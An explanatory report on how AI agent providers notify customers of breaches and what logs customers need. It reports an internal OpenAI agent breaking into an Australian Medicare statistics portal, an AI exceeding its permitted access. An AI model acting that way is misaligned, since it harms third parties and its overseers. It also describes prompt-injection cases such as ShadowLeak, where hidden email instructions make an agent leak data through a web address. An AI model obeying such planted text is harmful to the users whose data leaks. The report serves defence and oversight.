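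HIPAA requires a vendor to notify the hospital of a breach without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering it. Anthropic's deadline is 48 hours, but HIPAA defines discovery more strictly. The 60 days start on the day the vendor knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a provider could not postpone the deadline by ignoring clear signs of a leak in its own logs. Article 33 of the GDPR has no equivalent wording for processors.

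### Flaws fixed on the provider's servers

When researchers report an attack like ShadowLeak, the provider learns that data could have leaked, but not whether any did. The GDPR requires the provider to notify customers only of an actual breach, so it can fix the flaw without telling them unless it finds that someone's data was leaked.

A CVE usually identifies a flaw that customers need to patch, but customers have nothing to install when the flaw is on the provider's servers. In June 2024, Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to act. Its notices for EchoLeak and SearchLeak fit that policy. The policy did not cover the fault that left files out of Copilot's audit records, because Microsoft rated it below critical.

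That severity rating was a poor guide to what customers needed to know. They had nothing to patch, but conclusions they had already drawn from the records might have been wrong.

OpenAI's customers could read about ShadowLeak because Radware published it in September 2025, about six weeks after the fix. A notice on the day of the fix would have given customers a reason to search their mail for the hidden instructions and save their compliance logs before OpenAI deleted them. The notice would not have let anyone repeat the attack, because the attack no longer worked.

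OpenAI has also disclosed a more conventional breach, at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. According to BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users*, an attacker gained access to Mixpanel's systems in November 2025 and obtained limited information about users of OpenAI's developer platform, but no chats or passwords. OpenAI knew that someone had taken data in that case, whereas it has not reported any victims of ShadowLeak.

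### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows how long a provider can take to give notice of an incident even after finding it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

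OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after identifying it. Under a 48-hour rule like the one in Anthropic's addendum, the notice would have been due by 14 August at the latest. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

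Unlike the victim of a customer data leak, Services Australia was not a customer whose data OpenAI was processing, so terms like those in OpenAI's addendum would not have covered it. The agent broke into someone else's system while carrying out OpenAI's own research task, whereas in ShadowLeak an outsider hijacked an agent that had permission to read the victim's mail. The agency also ran the server that the agent attacked, so its own logs could have recorded the requests. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

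The case shows that OpenAI can search the records of a very large number of agent runs and reconstruct what the agent did in one of them. Its email described the files and settings the agent had read and a test file it had created, and offered supporting evidence. OpenAI could still provide this information 83 days after the breach, but it keeps customers' compliance logs for 30 days. It may keep less detailed records of customers' sessions than of its own training and evaluation runs, partly for privacy reasons.

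Some of the delay came after OpenAI sent the email, which went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A company that relies on its provider for breach notices should check which address the provider will use and who reads it at weekends.

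## How much logging customers should be given

The law mostly lets the provider decide what customers' logs contain, so a customer that wants more has to argue for it. At most, it could ask for a record of every web request an agent makes on its behalf, including the full address. Its first argument is that only the provider can observe the request as it leaves, but the customer loses any data the request leaks and has to explain the loss to its regulator and staff.

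A company that cannot find out what leaked can still meet its legal duty, but only by reporting the worst case and alarming many people needlessly. In the payroll example, it could warn everyone whose details were in the HR manager's mailbox, perhaps thousands of people, when the agent had leaked one person's address.

Buyers often can't tell from published descriptions whether a product's log lists every page an agent opened, which weakens the argument that customers who want better logs should buy a different product. Providers also have little reason to compete on logging, because a detailed log makes it easier for customers to prove that the provider's agent leaked their data.

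### Storm-0558 and the logs that cost extra

Microsoft and its customers had a similar dispute over email in 2023. That May, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government began reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

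Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw, Microsoft's servers also accepted it for business and government mail. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The emails went straight from Microsoft's servers to the intruders, so the victims' own firewalls could not record the theft.

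The State Department was the first to notice. On 15 June its security staff found anomalies, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, Microsoft's log of individual message reads. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the detection to both the log and the department's knowledge of which applications normally opened its mail. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

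They could do this only because the department paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included the log. Few if any of the other victims had the log. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the victims it identified, but it couldn't give them past entries because it had never collected those for customers without the licence. The Commerce Department first heard on 21 June, from Microsoft, that the intruders had taken its data. Audit logs that Microsoft later supplied dated the first access to 6 June. British victims also lacked the log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

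SC Media reported that Senator Ron Wyden compared Microsoft's pricing for security logs to "selling a car and then charging extra for seatbelts and airbags." According to CISA (2023), its staff had already spent several years identifying important logs that cost extra under Microsoft's basic business licence.

Microsoft agreed to expand free logging on 19 July, eight days after it first disclosed the intrusion. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra charge, and doubled the default retention from 90 to 180 days. According to SC Media's *Microsoft finally expands free logging to all federal clients*, the government rollout did not begin until seven months after the disclosure.

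The Cyber Safety Review Board made a nonbinding recommendation that cloud companies across the industry stop selling detailed security logs as an extra and agree on a minimum standard. Under that standard, every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud company itself, would produce a log entry. The customer could read the entry for free, and the company would keep it for at least six months.

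### How far the comparison goes

In both cases the customer's data leaves from someone else's servers, and the provider decides whether to make the only useful record. Storm-0558 also shows that a provider can't later produce a log it never collected. Microsoft dated the intrusion from 15 May, but logs were usually kept for only 30 days, and the board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. OpenAI also keeps its customers' compliance logs for 30 days.

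The comparison is weaker on detection. The Big Yellow Taxi rule looked for applications that didn't normally open the department's mail. It probably wouldn't trigger in an attack like ShadowLeak, because the application is ChatGPT, reading a mailbox that the employee connected to it. Storm-0558 also had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, which gave the staff many chances to notice, while ShadowLeak needed only a single web request.

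The board's proposed standard applies to access to customer data. It would cover the agent reading the HR email, but it may not cover the agent's request to open a stranger's web page.

Blame is also harder to assign when an agent is hijacked. The board concluded that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let the intruders in, but with a hijacked agent, an outsider wrote the instructions, the employee connected the mailbox and the provider's model followed the instructions. This weakens the argument that the provider should supply free logs because it was at fault, but not the argument that it should do so because it holds the evidence. The precedent is good support for giving customers logs to investigate with, but much weaker support for expecting customers to catch leaks that way.

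### A minimum record

Ten fields would be enough to investigate a leak like ShadowLeak. The table shows them for the 09:14 request in the payroll example, with invented names.

| Field | Sample entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 09:14:07 UTC | Places the request after the mailbox search |
| User | hr.manager@company.example | Identifies whose connectors the agent could use |
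| Session | Conversation 7c41, run 3 | Links the request to the rest of the task |
| Tool | Browser on the provider's servers | Explains why the company's gateway has no entry |
| Full address | hr-lookup.example/check?id=SmFuZSBEb2UgNCBNaWxsIExhbmU= | Gives the destination and the stolen data |
| Redirects | None | Exposes a harmless address that forwards to another site |
| Method | GET | Indicates whether to expect data outside the address |
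| Bytes sent | 431 | Limits how much could have left in this request |
| Private sources read earlier in the run | 30 Gmail messages, listed by ID | Limits what the agent could have leaked from the mailbox |
| Provider's decision | Allowed | Separates a leak from a failed attempt |

The last part of the URL decodes to "Jane Doe 4 Mill Lane". With this log entry, the company would know on Friday that the new employee's home address had left through ChatGPT three days earlier, but it still couldn't prove that the caller got the address that way.

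The byte count has to cover the whole request. A GET request, the ordinary kind that fetches a page, normally has no body, so counting only the body would give zero even if the address contained the stolen data. A POST request, the kind a web form often sends, can carry the data in its body while the address looks harmless. The investigator would then learn how much data left but not what it was.

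The record should include blocked requests too. A blocked request suggests that somebody's mailbox contains a malicious email, which the company could delete before the attacker finds a version that works.

These fields would not include evidence of Check Point's DNS leak unless the provider also logged the domain names that code in its sandbox looks up. The company would also need the text of the pages to investigate an attack like SNOOP.

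### What OpenTelemetry already covers

Most of the ten fields exist in OpenTelemetry, the open standard that Anthropic and Manus use to stream their logs, but they are split between two sets of rules. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* covers ordinary web requests, and its core fields are stable. It requires software to record the method, server and full address of each request.

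Redirects are less certain to be logged. The software should make a separate entry for every attempt, including each redirect, but if it can't, it may make one entry with the address it first requested. In that case, if a harmless link redirected an agent to an attacker's site, the log would contain only the harmless link. Recording the size of the request is optional.

The second set, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers what agents do. It has fields for the conversation, the tool's name, the arguments the agent gave the tool, and the result. The arguments field is optional and carries a warning that it may contain sensitive information. Software that must record a web address under the first set can therefore leave it out under the second.

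OpenTelemetry's list of AI fields, *Gen AI*, also includes identifiers for data sources and retrieved documents, which could show which private sources an agent read. It has no field for whether the provider allowed or blocked a tool call. TinyFish's company newsletter *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that OpenTelemetry's conventions suit a developer looking for bugs better than an auditor, who needs to know who authorised the agent and within what limits.

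Providers have started to fill these gaps themselves. Anthropic records whether an employee approved or rejected each of Cowork's actions, and Manus adds the name and type of the connector. But a company using several assistants has to write separate detection rules for each.

A common logging format may take some time. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the AI conventions moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release by 21 August. Until they are released, field names can change and break a customer's searches. But the standard does not prevent a provider from exporting full addresses now.

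### Privacy, secrets and cost

A full record would expose a lot about employees. A single question to an agent about an illness, a trade union or a job elsewhere adds perhaps 50 web pages to the log. The employee chose none of those pages, but a manager who read the log might still hold them responsible for one that the agent opened by itself or because of hidden instructions.

Restricting who can read the addresses would help answer concerns about staff monitoring. OpenTelemetry describes an arrangement in which the main log holds only a reference to sensitive content, and the content itself is stored elsewhere with its own access rules. The security team could see the time, the tool and the provider's decision every day, but would need a second person's approval to open the full addresses. Many employers can already log the sites their staff visit, and compliance logs already contain the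 prompts, which are more revealing than the pages, but pointing this out won't persuade a company that has deliberately chosen not to monitor its staff so closely.

Personal accounts should stay out of an employer's log, though excluding them can delay help when one is breached. After Storm-0558, legal restrictions initially prevented Microsoft from telling government agencies which employees' personal accounts the intruders had read, so the agencies took longer to help those employees.

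Another objection is that the log becomes a second copy of whatever leaked. Jane Doe's address would be in the company's SIEM as well as in the attacker's hands. Logging harmless browsing is also a risk, because many web addresses contain passwords, session codes or signed links that open a private file for anyone who has them. A company would take on that risk every day for evidence it may never need. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for URL* warns that recording web addresses can be a security risk, and requires software to remove the values of parameters it identifies as sensitive.

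However, automatic removal can hide information that a customer needs. The convention for web requests recommends hiding the value of any parameter called "sig", because storage services use that name for the signature on a private link. If the attacker in the example had called the parameter "sig" instead of "id", the log would read "sig=REDACTED", and the company would have lost the one value it needed.

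Replacing each value with a hash (a fixed-length code computed from the text) has a similar weakness. To check whether the agent had sent "Jane Doe 4 Mill Lane", an investigator would have to guess the exact wording and encoding it had used. Encrypting the full web address and keeping the key from people who use the log daily protects the secret and preserves the evidence.

The minimum record is cheap to store. The organisation in the earlier example made 5 million page requests a day. At 1 kB per entry, that is 5 GB a day, or 900 GB over 180 days, which would fit on one ordinary disk. A SIEM that charges by volume would make the record more expensive to search. Keeping the text of each page as well, at perhaps 100 kB per page, would bring the total to about 90 TB.

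Reading the log is the larger expense. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, and it thought smaller ones would find this difficult. The State Department's rules drew on three years' experience. A small company could end up paying, through its subscription, for a log that nobody opens. But it can benefit without reading the log every day, because if something goes wrong, it can hire an investigator for a week, who will need those entries.

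### Attackers and central detection

An attacker could buy a business account, attack their own mailbox, read the provider's decisions in the log, and adjust the attack until the provider allowed it. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 used test accounts to work out how to get round some of its defences.

An attacker can already tell whether a request was blocked by checking whether it arrived at their server, so a list of addresses adds almost nothing. The reason for a block is more useful to them, particularly if the log includes the rule or a score, but a provider could export "blocked" and withhold the reason. Knowing that a log exists doesn't always help an intruder avoid it. CISA reproduced Storm-0558's method of taking mail and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries.

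The strongest objection is that providers can detect leaks better than any customer can. Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to 200 companies, and an agent at each one leaks a single record. Each company has only one odd request among millions, but the provider can see that agents at 200 unrelated customers contacted the same unfamiliar site in the same week, and it can block the next request before it is sent.

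Storm-0558 partly supports this. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Once it had revoked the stolen key, it knew that any further use of the key was malicious, and it could search for the intruders across all its customers.

Microsoft started looking, however, because a customer told it to. It had failed to detect the forged tokens, and it didn't have the logs to work out how the group got the key. Central detection also helps less when the attacker targets one company, since there is no pattern across customers to find. Some clues mean something only to the customer. A company can search its log for a name it planted, but the provider has no reason to think the name is unusual.

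Providers may also be slow to report what they find, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach. Central detection is probably the best hope of stopping a leak in progress, which is a good reason for providers to monitor their agents' traffic, but it doesn't justify leaving customers without a record.

### Four compromises

A provider could send alerts and keep the raw logs. This exposes the least about staff and is the least work for a small company, which would receive a short message instead of millions of entries. But it works only if the provider notices the leak and the customer believes the alert. After Storm-0558, some victims told the FBI that they had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and learned from the FBI about a month later that intruders had been in his account. An alert that included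 the ten fields for the suspicious request would be easier to believe and to check.

Alternatively, the provider could keep the full record and release part of it when a customer suspects an incident. The payroll company would ask for the log of one research task from Tuesday morning and receive about 50 lines, enough to find the 09:14 request. Nobody at the company could browse the staff's research out of curiosity. The arrangement fails if the provider hasn't kept the record, as the Commerce Department discovered. The department also received only portions of the logs that Microsoft did have, and couldn't make a complete assessment. A contract would therefore have to specify which fields the provider keeps, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over. It should also let the customer ask on suspicion alone, since the customer won't yet have proof of a breach.

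An independent audit would examine the provider's monitoring on behalf of all its customers, which suits companies that could never evaluate it themselves. But Wyden asked why the outside audits that Microsoft needed for government certification had not uncovered its failings, SecurityWeek reported. An audit of written procedures might miss a leak in the same way. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would plant fake records, leak them through an agent by several methods, and count how many the provider caught. Even if the provider did well, the payroll company could not use the audit to find out what happened on Tuesday.

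The last option is a basic log on every paid plan, which is closest to what Microsoft agreed to in 2023. The smaller business plans at OpenAI and Anthropic currently come with weaker records or none. The default settings would matter as much as the price, because a log that someone has to switch on will often be off when a leak happens. *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, quotes his complaint that, after an earlier hack, Microsoft blamed customers for using the default logging settings it had chosen.

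Basic logs and release on request work well together. If the provider recorded the ten fields by default on every paid plan and kept them for six months, as the board proposed for cloud data, large customers could stream the logs to a SIEM and small ones could leave them with the provider until needed. Staff would have some protection from casual monitoring, and the provider could keep looking for attacks across all its customers. The provider would bear most of the cost and would have to keep records that could later be used against it.
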